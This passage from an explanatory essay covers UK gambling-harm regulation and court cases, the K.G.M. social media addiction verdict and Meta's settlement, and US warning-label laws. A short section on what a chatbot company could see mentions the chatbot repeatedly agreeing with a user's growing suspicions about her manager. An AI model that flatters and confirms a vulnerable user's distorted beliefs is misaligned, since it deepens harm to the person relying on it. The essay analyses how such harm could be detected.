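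The customers who most need these tools may avoid them. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) lists refusing to use them as a possible sign of harm, along with repeatedly changing a deposit limit, taking frequent time-outs and setting limits "so high as to be meaningless". The Commission also considers adults aged 18 to 24 especially vulnerable, partly because they have little motivation to protect themselves.

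The Gambling Commission has tried to make financial limits harder to overlook. Its *Blog posts* describe changes to these limits from October 2025, with more the following summer. Firms must now prompt new customers to set a limit before their first deposit. The prompt comes before gambling has had much chance to affect customers' judgement, but they can still choose a very high limit or decline to set one.

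### The duty to watch and act

The Gambling Commission requires firms to look for customers who do not protect themselves. Its binding rule, in *Remote customer interaction*, has 14 requirements. They form a cycle in which the firm identifies possible harm, acts on it and checks whether the action worked. A firm that breaks the rule can be fined, lose its licence or be prosecuted.

Monitoring starts when the customer opens an account, so that a firm does not miss early signs while waiting for a pattern to appear. It must use at least seven kinds of indicator:

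- how much the customer spends
- patterns in their spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour, such as chasing losses
- what the customer tells the firm, including complaints and expressions of anger
- how they use limits, time-outs and other tools
- account details, such as failed deposits

Under the guidance, firms should consider these together, because some people can comfortably lose thousands of pounds and others can't afford to lose fifty. Firms should also take account of anything they learn about a customer's circumstances. In one case the Commission uses as a lesson, a firm kept offering bonuses to a customer who had told it they were recently bereaved and struggling with gambling.

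The firm then has to match its response to the number and seriousness of the signs.

| Strength of action | Examples from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Early | Pop-ups or emails encouraging limits; information about the customer's spending |
| Medium | A phone call; directions to support; less direct marketing |
| Medium-strong | Requiring the customer to set a spending limit; hiding some products |
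| Strong | Stopping direct marketing and new bonuses; setting a limit or time-out for the customer |
| Very strong | Closing the account |

A firm does not have to work through the table in order. If a new customer shows strong signs of harm on the first night, the firm's first response should be strong. Strong signs must also trigger automatic action, such as an immediate block on deposits, because some of the riskiest gambling happens overnight when few staff are working. The customer can contest an automated decision and have a person review it.

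Afterwards, the firm has to find out whether the customer's gambling changed, and do more if it did not. It must also test its approach as a whole and show the Commission the results. This is more than the FDA asked of anyone after 2004. Firms don't always comply. In one enforcement case, the Commission found that a firm's only automatic controls were financial and that it did not evaluate its contacts with customers.

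Each year, a firm must also intervene with a share of its customers at least equal to the rate of problem gambling for the products it offers. If that rate were 3 per cent, a firm with 100,000 customers would have to intervene with at least 3,000 of them. This minimum makes it hard for a firm to say that it looked and found nobody. It does much less to ensure that the firm finds the right 3,000 people or helps them, since an early-stage pop-up can count as an intervention.

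### Financial checks and limits on stakes

A firm can see what a customer spends but not what they can afford, so the Gambling Commission has added a financial vulnerability check. This is a search of public records for signs such as bankruptcy orders and unpaid debts. According to the Commission, the check first applied in August 2024 to customers with net deposits (money paid in minus money withdrawn) of £500 in 30 days, and the threshold fell to £150 in February 2025.

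The Gambling Commission announced plans for a more thorough check in *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026). Credit reference agencies would tell firms whether their highest-spending customers were in financial difficulty. The Commission cited evidence that these customers are two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year.

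| Check | Net deposits above which it applies, age 25 and over | Under 25 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial vulnerability check | £150 in 30 days | Same | In force |
| Financial risk assessment, first stage (largest firms) | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours | No start date yet |
| Financial risk assessment, final stage | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days | No start date yet |

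*Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had named the groups that will work on the assessments and would confirm the first stage's timetable at the end of the year. During the early stages, the Commission will not punish firms for failing to act on an assessment, but all their existing duties still apply.

The first stage would miss a lot of harm that builds slowly. A 40-year-old who deposited and lost £200 every day would lose £18,000 in 90 days without approaching £5,000 in a single day. Under the final rules, she would cross the £3,000 threshold on day 16. She would cross the vulnerability check's £150 threshold on the first day, but if she was spending her savings, public records might show nothing wrong. Even the credit reference data could look fine until she missed a payment. The firm would have to notice her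 from the other indicators, such as growth in her spending.

Another approach protects people without identifying them. In April 2025, the government capped stakes on online slot games at £5 a spin for people aged 25 and over, and in May it capped them at £2 for those aged 18 to 24. This is a design duty, which requires a product to be made less harmful whatever its users know about the risks. British rules also make each spin last at least 2.5 seconds, so nobody can play more than 1,440 spins an hour on one game. On a slot that keeps 5 per cent of stakes, the most a player could expect to lose in an hour is £360 at £5 a spin (1,440 × £5 × 0.05), or £144 at £2. Players can still lose a great deal over many evenings, but more slowly and with more time to stop.

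### Customers who sued

The Commission can punish a firm that ignores signs of harm, but under the Gambling Act 2005, breaking the Commission's code does not by itself make the firm liable to its customers. To recover their money, customers have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it broke that duty, and that they lost money as a result.

In June 2006 Graham Calvert, a compulsive gambler who had begun betting by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill, asked the company to exclude him for six months. It agreed, as the New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2009) recounts. But the company's internal systems failed to apply the exclusion, according to the Litigation Letter's *Gambling debts*, and Calvert went on to lose over £2 million.

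The trial judge found that William Hill owed Calvert a limited duty of care. According to *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS, the duty arose from the company's self-exclusion policy and its response to Calvert's request. William Hill had broken that duty, but Calvert still lost because the judge concluded that gambling would have ruined him anyway. The Court of Appeal upheld this result later that year.

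This is hard on the people with the most serious problems, because the more compulsively a customer gambles, the easier it is for a firm to show that they would have lost the money somewhere else. The judge's conclusion also made sense in 2006, when excluding yourself from one bookmaker left all the others open. GAMSTOP may have weakened that conclusion. If a firm now accepts someone who has registered with GAMSTOP, it is harder for the firm to argue that the person would have lost the same money at another licensed site, although they could still have lost it at an unlicensed site or in a betting shop.

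Lee Gibson, a landlord with a large property portfolio, lost over £1.4 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019. Unlike Calvert, he had not told the bookmaker he had a gambling problem, but he argued that Betfair knew or should have known. The High Court rejected his claim in 2024, and Wiggin's *High Court confirms Calvert* (2024) summarised the decision as denying that the industry owes customers a general duty of care. The judge also thought that Gibson would have gambled elsewhere if Betfair had stopped him.

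In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal and upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known of his gambling problem. Gibson had hidden the problem, misled the company about his gambling and shown it evidence that he was wealthy. In June 2018, when he had lost about £1 million, Betfair suspended his account during a money-laundering check. Once Betfair was satisfied about where his money came from, his account manager asked whether he was comfortable with what he was spending, and he said he was.

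The appeal judges chose not to decide whether Betfair had owed Gibson a duty of care, because he would have lost either way. The High Court's ruling against such a duty therefore stands, but no higher court has endorsed it. One of Gibson's better arguments, reported in The Independent, was that Betfair took on some responsibility by giving him a VIP manager whose role was to maintain or increase his betting. That argument may do better in a case where the customer was more open with the firm.

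Gibson's case also concerned older rules. The 2015 version set out what firms should do if they had concerns about a customer, and the trial judge called the provisions in place until 2019 relatively undemanding. He accepted that it would have been very difficult to identify a problem gambler from data alone. The Court of Appeal said that whether data analysis can do this today is a different question. Firms now have to analyse their customers' behaviour, so they will find it harder to argue that they could not have known a customer was a problem gambler.

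His answer to the account manager shows why asking people how they are isn't enough. Gibson concealed his problem, but a customer who could no longer recognise the problem could have given the same answer honestly. Asking is still worthwhile, as the Parkinson's screening studies showed, but a firm shouldn't rely on a reassuring answer when the person's behaviour suggests a problem.

In a third case, a problem gambler known as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming for using his personal data to send him targeted marketing. He had taken actions that indicated agreement, but the trial judge held that this was not valid consent because his choices came from a "damaged and defective condition of personal autonomy".

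The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). It held that consent under data protection law depends on what the company told the person and what the person did in response. An impaired ability to choose is irrelevant, even if the company knew about it. The judges reasoned that a company could otherwise never be sure it had consent, since any customer might have a hidden addiction or be acting under a blackmailer's threats.

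That is a sensible worry about a rule that every website has to follow, but it leaves a large gap between legal consent and what Faden and Beauchamp call autonomous authorisation. Ines's tick in the box would probably pass this test even if she had made it in September. The ruling covers only data and marketing, not whether a company must protect a customer it can see is struggling. If anything, it makes a separate duty to intervene more important, because consent law will not protect that customer.

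### Objections to watching customers

Many gamblers dislike financial checks and do not see why a bookmaker should know about their debts. Writing for the Commission in *Financial risk assessments update*, Rhodes (2026) responds that fewer than 3 per cent of accounts will need a risk assessment. Firms will receive an overall risk rating and information on defaults, arrears and debt management plans. The assessment will not affect anyone's credit score, and firms may not use the information commercially. Rhodes also argues that the assessments will replace many of the checks in which firms now demand bank statements and other documents. The pilot suggests that fewer than one account in 1,000 will need an assessment that the credit reference agencies cannot provide automatically.

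Credit data can also be wrong or out of date. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, the Commission accepts that differences between credit reference agencies remain a problem. Rhodes replies that where the agencies disagree, the most likely error is to underestimate someone's difficulties. That makes false accusations less likely, but it also means the checks will miss some of the people they are meant to identify.

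Privacy is a slightly weaker argument against monitoring how people gamble, because firms already do it for their own purposes. Gibson's lawyers said his VIP manager received regular reports of which of the manager's customers had lost the most each day. A firm that studies someone's betting to decide which bonus to offer can hardly object that studying it for signs of harm is too intrusive, though the customer can still object to both.

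Other critics accept the privacy safeguards but object to the paternalism. They ask why anyone should check your finances when you place a bet if nobody does when you buy a car. Rhodes answers that Parliament decided long ago to regulate gambling because of the harm it can cause. That explains why the Commission has authority, but it won't persuade someone who thinks Parliament was wrong. Rhodes also says that high spenders are more likely to be in financial difficulty, but this is a correlation, and some of them may have had debts before they gambled. A better defence is that early interventions, such as a message about spending or a call from staff, leave the customer free to carry on, and the firm has to justify anything stronger by the signs it has found. The objection is stronger when a firm closes the account of someone who is spending their own money as they wish.

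The industry's most practical argument is that customers will leave for unlicensed sites, which have no checks. Evans (2026), in *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’, industry reacts*, reports the industry's angry response to the July announcement. The courts' findings that Calvert and Gibson would have gambled elsewhere suggest that determined gamblers do move, though neither finding was about unlicensed sites. Rhodes replies that demands for documents already drive people away, that the new assessments should reduce those demands, and that customers are less likely to leave if firms respond proportionately. Both claims are plausible but untested, and the Commission would learn more by measuring how many customers leave after an assessment and where they go.

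Firms also have reasons not to look hard for customers with gambling problems. High spenders are a small proportion of customers but bring in a significant proportion of revenue, as Rhodes acknowledges. Negligence law can make this worse. William Hill owed Calvert a duty partly because it had offered self-exclusion, and Betfair won partly because it did not know about Gibson's problem. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a firm is safer if it promises customers little and knows little about them. The Commission's rules counter this by requiring every firm to monitor customers and to intervene with a minimum number of them. A firm that chooses not to monitor breaks its licence conditions whether or not any customer sues. The rules only work if the regulator checks that firms comply, and the temporary promise not to punish inaction after a risk assessment weakens the pressure on firms just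 as they start to receive better information.

### What a chatbot company could see

A bookmaker mostly sees how much money and time a customer spends gambling. It learns about the customer's life only if they tell its staff, as the bereaved customer did. A chatbot company that keeps conversations may hold months of a person's own account of their life, along with all the chatbot's replies.

The company could see that Ines's conversations had moved later into the night, that she now mentioned her sister only as an enemy, and that she had written about leaving her job. It could see whether her suspicions about her manager had grown stronger, how often she asked the chatbot to confirm them, and whether she had begun to ask it for instructions instead of opinions. It could also check how often the chatbot had agreed with her. A bookmaker has no comparable information about its customers. Most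 importantly, the company could compare Ines in September with Ines in January, the comparison she finds hardest to make herself.

These signals are rich but much more ambiguous than a failed deposit. Ines might be writing a novel about a paranoid employee. Her manager might really be treating her badly, and people stop speaking to their sisters for many reasons. The Commission could draw on research linking gambling patterns to harm, and on national surveys to set its minimum number of interventions. There is no established rate of chatbot harm that a regulator could use in the same way. Reading private conversations for signs of mental decline is also far more intrusive than looking up four facts about someone's debts, and users who knew about it might stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that keeps no records.

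The early steps in the Commission's table would be the easiest to copy. A company could tell Ines that she now talks to the chatbot twice as long as she did in January, mostly after midnight, and ask whether that is what she wants. If the company had misread the situation, she would lose little. Closing her account would be much riskier. A gambler whose account closes loses a way to spend money, but Ines might lose the only company she has at night. She could also open an account with another chatbot within minutes.

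## The first social media addiction verdict and the settlements that followed

Britain's gambling regulator requires firms to monitor their customers. No US regulator licenses social media companies in this way, so thousands of Americans who say these products slowly harmed them have had to sue. The first such case to reach a verdict ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of a danger. The plaintiff, whose first name is Kaley, appears in court papers as K.G.M. Her trial was a test case, which lawyers and judges use to see how juries may decide many similar lawsuits.

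### A childhood on the apps

K.G.M. was 20 when she testified. Schulze and Leib (2026), in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*, report that she began using YouTube at six and, according to her lawyer, Instagram at ten. She blamed the apps for anxiety, depression and body image problems, and said she still used social media.

Her lawyers objected to endlessly scrolling feeds, autoplaying videos and recommendation systems that keep choosing whatever is likely to hold a user's attention. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* describes the complaint as being about missing stopping points. Autoplay removes the small decision a viewer makes by pressing play, so a child can watch for three hours without ever deciding to continue.

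In her *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court refused the companies' requests to end the case before trial. The evidence she cited included K.G.M.'s testimony that autoplay contributed to her addiction and that TikTok's endless scrolling interfered with her sleep. An expert witness, Dr Bagot, had concluded that such features can cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described. Kuhl held that there was enough evidence for a jury to decide whether they had harmed K.G.M., including evidence about how Instagram had affected her use "over time".

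K.G.M.'s lawyers used internal documents and company witnesses to show what the companies knew, according to the law firm summary *Landmark $6 Million Verdict Holds Social Media Platforms Liable* (Nunez, Harper and German, 2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the word "addiction" but testified that some people spend too much time on the app, which he called "problematic use". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, admitted that it was difficult to keep children under 13 off Instagram. Neither man conceded that Instagram makes children ill, but their testimony made it hard for Meta to claim that it had never thought about overuse or had no reason to expect users under 13.

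The companies answered that K.G.M.'s difficulties had other causes. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that her mental health problems had begun before she used TikTok, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, pointed to many other documented causes. Both settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums. Google argued that she could not prove causation, and Kuhl agreed that the question was "undeniably complex" but left it to the jury. Meta maintains publicly that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

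### What the jury was asked

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has seven questions. The first two concern ordinary negligence, and the other five concern failure to warn.

| Question | What jurors had to decide about Meta |
|---|---|
| 1 | Was it negligent in the design or operation of Instagram? |
| 2 | Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? |
| 3 | Did it know, or should it have known, that the design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, in foreseeable use by a minor? |
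| 4 | Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger? |
| 5 | Did it fail to warn adequately? |
| 6 | Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have warned of the danger or explained how to use the platform safely? |
| 7 | Was the failure to warn or instruct a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? |

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and to the same questions in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The vote was 10 to 2 on every question. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

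Question 1 is about the company's conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* reports that the jury found the platforms "defectively designed", but the verdict form never mentions a defect. The jury decided whether Meta had taken reasonable care, whereas a finding of defect would have required it to judge the product itself. The words "or operation" extend the question to how Meta ran Instagram after launching it, which would matter for any product that its maker keeps changing. The jury did not have to say which feature was at fault, or whether the fault lay in design or operation, so the verdict is not a finding against infinite scroll or autoplay in particular.

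On question 2, California law requires a substantial factor to be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the main cause. American University (2026) overstates this test as "a major contributing factor". Meta could therefore lose on this question even if it is right that no single app explains a teenager's depression.

Question 3 begins the warning claim and limits it to danger "when used by a minor". Question 4 concerns "users" in general and is the closest the form comes to the problem of insight. But jurors could answer yes without deciding whether K.G.M. had lost insight, because someone who has never heard of a danger does not realise it either. The evidence in Kuhl's ruling mostly concerns this kind of ignorance. The parties agreed that neither K.G.M. nor her mother had ever seen a warning about Instagram's safety, and her mother testified that she "didn't realize the harm it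 could do".

Companies usually respond to this part of a warning claim by arguing that the danger was obvious. Every parent knows that a child can spend too long on a phone, and Mosseri's description of problematic use fits that. It is less obvious that the hours might contribute to depression or change how a girl sees her body. A six-year-old could not be expected to realise either. But the answer to question 4 may change as the danger becomes better known. Someone who joins Instagram in 2027, after a widely reported verdict, will find it harder to argue that users do not realise the risk, even if she is no better at noticing the effects on herself.

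Questions 5 and 6 depended partly on what counts as a warning. Meta and ByteDance stressed that K.G.M. had not read their terms of service. Kuhl answered that K.G.M.'s claim was about the kind of warning as well as its absence, since K.G.M.'s expert wanted warnings to be "large" and "prominently placed". Question 6 also allowed jurors to fault Meta for giving no instructions on safe use. A company might satisfy that part by giving practical advice, such as keeping phones out of a child's bedroom, without first settling every scientific question.

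### Would a warning have changed anything?

A warning claim about compulsive use is most likely to fail on Question 7. According to Nunez and colleagues, both companies argued that no warning could have changed K.G.M.'s behaviour, because she kept coming back for the content. The argument has some merit, since she was still using social media at the time of the trial, after years of suing over its dangers.

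K.G.M.'s best evidence came from her mother, who learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes* long after K.G.M. had started using the apps. Her mother testified that if she had known earlier, K.G.M. would not have had a phone at all. The judges in *Canterbury* distrusted such hindsight testimony, but it is believable that a parent would delay giving a young child a phone. The mother would have been deciding for someone else, before any habit had formed, and the judgement at risk was her daughter's.

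A warning on a sign-up screen might never have reached K.G.M.'s mother, since a ten-year-old can open an account alone. In refusing ByteDance's request, Kuhl wrote that jurors might conclude that warnings would "eventually" have alerted K.G.M., her mother or both. On that reasoning, a warning could work through repetition or through a relative who sees it later. A yes to question 7 does not show that K.G.M. herself would have stopped scrolling if she had seen a warning, because jurors did not have to say on the form whose behaviour a warning would have changed.

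No one can tell how much of the money was for the missing warning. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* allowed damages if jurors answered yes to either question 2 or question 7, and the jury gave one figure for both. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, having found by clear and convincing evidence that Meta and YouTube had each acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Jurors assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million of the $6 million total and YouTube owes $1.8 million.

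The form had lines only for Meta and YouTube, and the percentages had to add up to 100, so they only divide responsibility between those two companies. They do not mean that Instagram caused 70 per cent of K.G.M.'s depression, or that TikTok, Snapchat and her life outside the apps caused none of it.

### Design, content and Section 230

K.G.M.'s lawyers built the case around the platforms' design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A claim that other people's posts had damaged her body image would probably have failed. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies repeatedly objected during the five-week trial that questions were straying into content.

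In her pretrial ruling, Kuhl reasoned that infinite scroll could itself cause harm even if the content it kept K.G.M. looking at was also harmful. The law does not protect a company merely because the injury would not have happened without somebody else's posts. The companies also relied on the First Amendment, arguing that arranging posts is an editorial choice like a newspaper's. Kuhl replied that the disputed features affect people "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". She had not accepted every design claim, though, and had ruled in 2024 that Section 230 barred claims over some features.

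Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that Instagram's design features do nothing without the content. If every post were a video of paint drying, he says, nobody would be addicted, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The law professor Eric Goldman likewise calls the line between design and content "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, and warns that plaintiffs will always sue over design if it gets them past Section 230. Another scholar quoted there replies that Congress wanted to spare companies the burden of policing posts, and that a claim against one engagement-maximising feature does not create that burden.

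The paint example shows that the features need content to do harm, but not that they add nothing to the harm. Suppose K.G.M. had seen the same posts in a feed that stopped after 20 of them. If she would then have put down the phone and slept, the endless feed contributed to the harm, however attractive the posts were. This comparison works well for scrolling and autoplay. It works much less well for recommendations, because a system that recommends different posts has changed the content, so Goldman's objection is strongest there.

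Kuhl refused on 9 June 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her finding of substantial evidence that K.G.M. was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". She noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She again rejected the First Amendment defence, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), published by K.G.M.'s lawyers, also quotes her view that the evidence supported a finding of "willful and conscious disregard" by Meta for the safety of minors. A finding of substantial evidence means that the jury had a reasonable basis for its answer,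 and the two jurors who disagreed could also have been reasonable.

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's on 15 July. News outlets had reported no decision on either appeal by early December. If the appeal judges reject Kuhl's distinction between design and content, they could overturn the warning findings as well as the negligence findings, because both depend on harm from how the companies designed or ran their platforms.

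### The dispute over cause

Teenagers who use social media heavily tend to report somewhat worse mental health than light users, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference social media causes. As with heavy chatbot use, unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on social media, or something else, such as bullying at school, may cause both. Social media may also help some young people and harm others, in which case a small average effect would hide both. The companies say their apps give young people a safe place to express themselves, and this may be an important benefit for an isolated teenager.

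A plaintiff's lawyers must prove that the product can cause the harm, which was the subject of Bagot's general report, and that it did so in their client. This research often doesn't distinguish the two, and the second can be difficult to prove even if the first is settled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of heavy users become depressed, compared with 14 per cent of light users who are otherwise alike. Heavy use would then account for 6 cases of depression in every 100 heavy users, which would be a serious public health problem. But those 6 would be only 30 per cent of the 20 who became depressed, so heavy use would probably not be the reason for any one of them, picked at random.

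K.G.M. could respond to such a figure with evidence about herself, such as her lost sleep. She could also argue that the apps had worsened an existing illness, which the 30 per cent does not measure because it covers only people who become depressed. Kuhl made this second point in answer to ByteDance, holding that a jury could decide whether later use had "contributed to or increased" earlier problems.

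Recovery after stopping was persuasive evidence against the Parkinson's drugs, but it is harder to observe with social media. K.G.M. never gave up social media for good, and teenagers who do often change other things at the same time, such as their bedtime and their friends. The jury had to decide on the evidence available, and ten jurors found K.G.M.'s account more likely than not, which is all a civil case requires. Their verdict is a reasonable basis for paying her, but researchers cannot use it to work out how often social media harms children or by how much.

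### One verdict and many settlements

More verdicts might have clarified the issue, but few other juries have had the chance to reach one. The next two young people selected for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The first school district selected settled with all the companies.

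A second Los Angeles trial began with jury selection on 28 October 2026. It was to decide the claims of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said they had begun using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only remaining defendant. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that Snap had settled too.

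The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had brought that case over child exploitation and Meta's public statements about safety, and the jury did not decide whether a warning would have protected a particular user. By early November, the K.G.M. verdict was still the only one a jury had reached on a young person's own claim of social media addiction.

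Settlements are hard to interpret as evidence about harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because another bad verdict would make thousands of other claims more expensive to settle. Plaintiffs may accept because a trial is painful and they could get nothing. Test-case trials are supposed to give both sides information about the remaining cases, and they learn less each time a case settles just before a verdict.

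### What Meta agreed to change

The largest settlement came from separate lawsuits in which state attorneys general accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by young people, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. Their trial began in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that 52 attorneys general were involved and that the maximum payment is $17.1 billion. The breakdown in *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) explains why other reports differ. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which makes 51, the number the California Attorney General used. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total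 to about $18 billion.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It guaranteed $12 billion, which states can spend on programmes such as youth mental health services. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's competitors accepting similar restrictions and payments. Bansal and Hendrix list TikTok, YouTube and Snap, but Meta mentioned only TikTok and YouTube, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

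A judge signed the agreement as a court order on 26 August, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), and Meta has six months to make most of the product changes, which apply to teenagers.

| Term | What it requires | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Generally two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook together | Meta |
| Night-time limit | Generally no access from midnight to 6 a.m., and limits on notifications | Meta |
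| Like and reaction counts | Hidden by default | Meta |
| Appearance filters | No filters that imitate certain cosmetic procedures | Meta |
| Age checks | Within a year, telling apart children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set accuracy | Meta |
| Feed | An option to see posts in date order, without personalisation | The teenager |
| "Productive pause" prompts | Messages meant to curb excessive use | The teenager |
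| Parental tools | More controls for parents | A parent |

Most of these terms require changes to the product's design, and they work even if a teenager sees nothing wrong with her use. With a pause prompt, she still has to judge whether she has had enough, but the two-hour limit stops her regardless. The case began with accusations of hiding risks, but the states obtained far more changes to the product than statements about its dangers.

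The settlement terms do not restrict infinite scroll. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, criticised this omission, and Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objected that the settlement relies too much on parents. The daily limit caps time on the feed without removing infinite scroll, much as the British cap on slot stakes slows losses without removing the slot machine. But two hours a day is 730 hours a year, and the limit seems to be based more on competition than on medicine, since Meta will tighten it and extend the night-time block if TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour limit. Meta argues that the protections will work properly only if its rivals join in. This is convenient for Meta but also plausible, because a teenager locked out of Instagram at nine in the evening can open TikTok.

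An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data and can report concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it can reject other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a platform-safety non-profit, points out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and other regulators considering similar limits might then never learn whether the limits reduced harm. Meta also says it will set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. That could help with the dispute over cause, although the heaviest users may be less willing than others to share their records.

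Other critics think the states went too far. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists several objections, including that age checks threaten anonymity and that the First Amendment would prevent the government from passing some of these terms as laws. For example, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that California could not dictate whether platforms showed like counts to minors by default, and less than a year later Meta agreed to hide them. A company can agree to limits that a legislature could not impose, but people who object on free-speech grounds had no vote on the agreement, and its terms expire after ten years.

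### From children to adults

K.G.M.'s age helped her at almost every step. The warning claim covered only danger to minors. Jurors did not have to consider whether a six-year-old had freely accepted the risk, and a parent could say what she would have done if warned. If an adult sued, the company would argue, correctly in many cases, that she had known the apps were absorbing, had preferred them to other ways of spending her evenings and was entitled to do so.

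The negligence claim might extend to adults more easily. Question 1 does not mention minors, and the reasoning that got the case past Section 230 does not depend on the user's age. According to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, companies will face pressure to scale back such features for children "and possibly for adults" if the verdicts survive. But reasonable care depends on who is likely to use a product and what they can be expected to manage, and a jury might well think an endless feed is careless for a ten-year-old but acceptable for a forty-year-old.

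An adult would also have trouble with question 7. Ines has no parent who controls her phone. Her sister was best placed to act on a warning about her, but no company had a duty to inform her sister, and her sister could not have taken the chatbot away. Ines would have to persuade a jury that she would have heeded the warning herself, and the company would ask about every evening she had knowingly stayed up late.

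Under the August settlement, a 17-year-old girl who now spends six hours a day on Instagram will lose access after two. When she turns 18, the limits will no longer apply, even if her habits and her ability to notice how they affect her are the same as the day before.

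## Laws requiring mental health warnings on social media

The jury in K.G.M.'s case decided that Meta and YouTube should have warned of a danger, but by then she had been using YouTube for most of her life. Four US states have passed laws requiring social media companies to warn users in advance. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, has sued to block all four. It argues that the laws compel speech by making private speakers carry a government message, which the First Amendment restricts.

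### Who would see a warning, and when

| Law | Who sees the warning | When | Who writes it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, HB 24-1136 | Minors | Pop-ups every 30 minutes after an hour's use in a day, or between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.; the company may provide general information instead | The company, on a subject set by the state | A federal judge blocked it in 2025; the state has appealed |
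| Minnesota, § 325M.335 | Account holders of any age | Every visit | The state health department | On hold since July |
| New York, General Business Law § 1521 | Anyone the company has not reasonably determined to be over 17, on apps with addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll | First visit of the day, and after three hours' use | The legislature | Due to start on 1 January 2027; NetChoice sued on 13 November |
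| California, AB 56 | Minors | First visit, and after three hours' use (as the bill stood in 2025) | The state | Due to start soon; NetChoice sued in October |

Minnesota's law covers adults as well as minors, although Ratnam (2026), in *state mandated social media warning labels open new front*, describes all four state laws as applying to users whom companies know to be minors. Minnesota's warning stays on the screen until the user leaves or "acknowledges the potential for harm and chooses to proceed". Users can't turn it off, and NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives the example of a 70-year-old professor who has to click through the same message for the thousandth time. New York's warning lasts 10 seconds, or 30 seconds after three hours of use, and users can't skip it, according to Pauze (2026), in *New York Wants To Force Social Media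 Apps To Display Mental Health*.

Colorado's law leaves more to companies. MediaPost's *Tech Group Seeks To Block Minnesota Social Media Warning Mandate* explains that they could either give minors information about how social media affects their brains and health or interrupt them with pop-ups. While California's bill was still before the state senate, The New York Sun's *‘Big Tech’ Sues To Stop Colorado Law* (2025) described the timing of the warnings.

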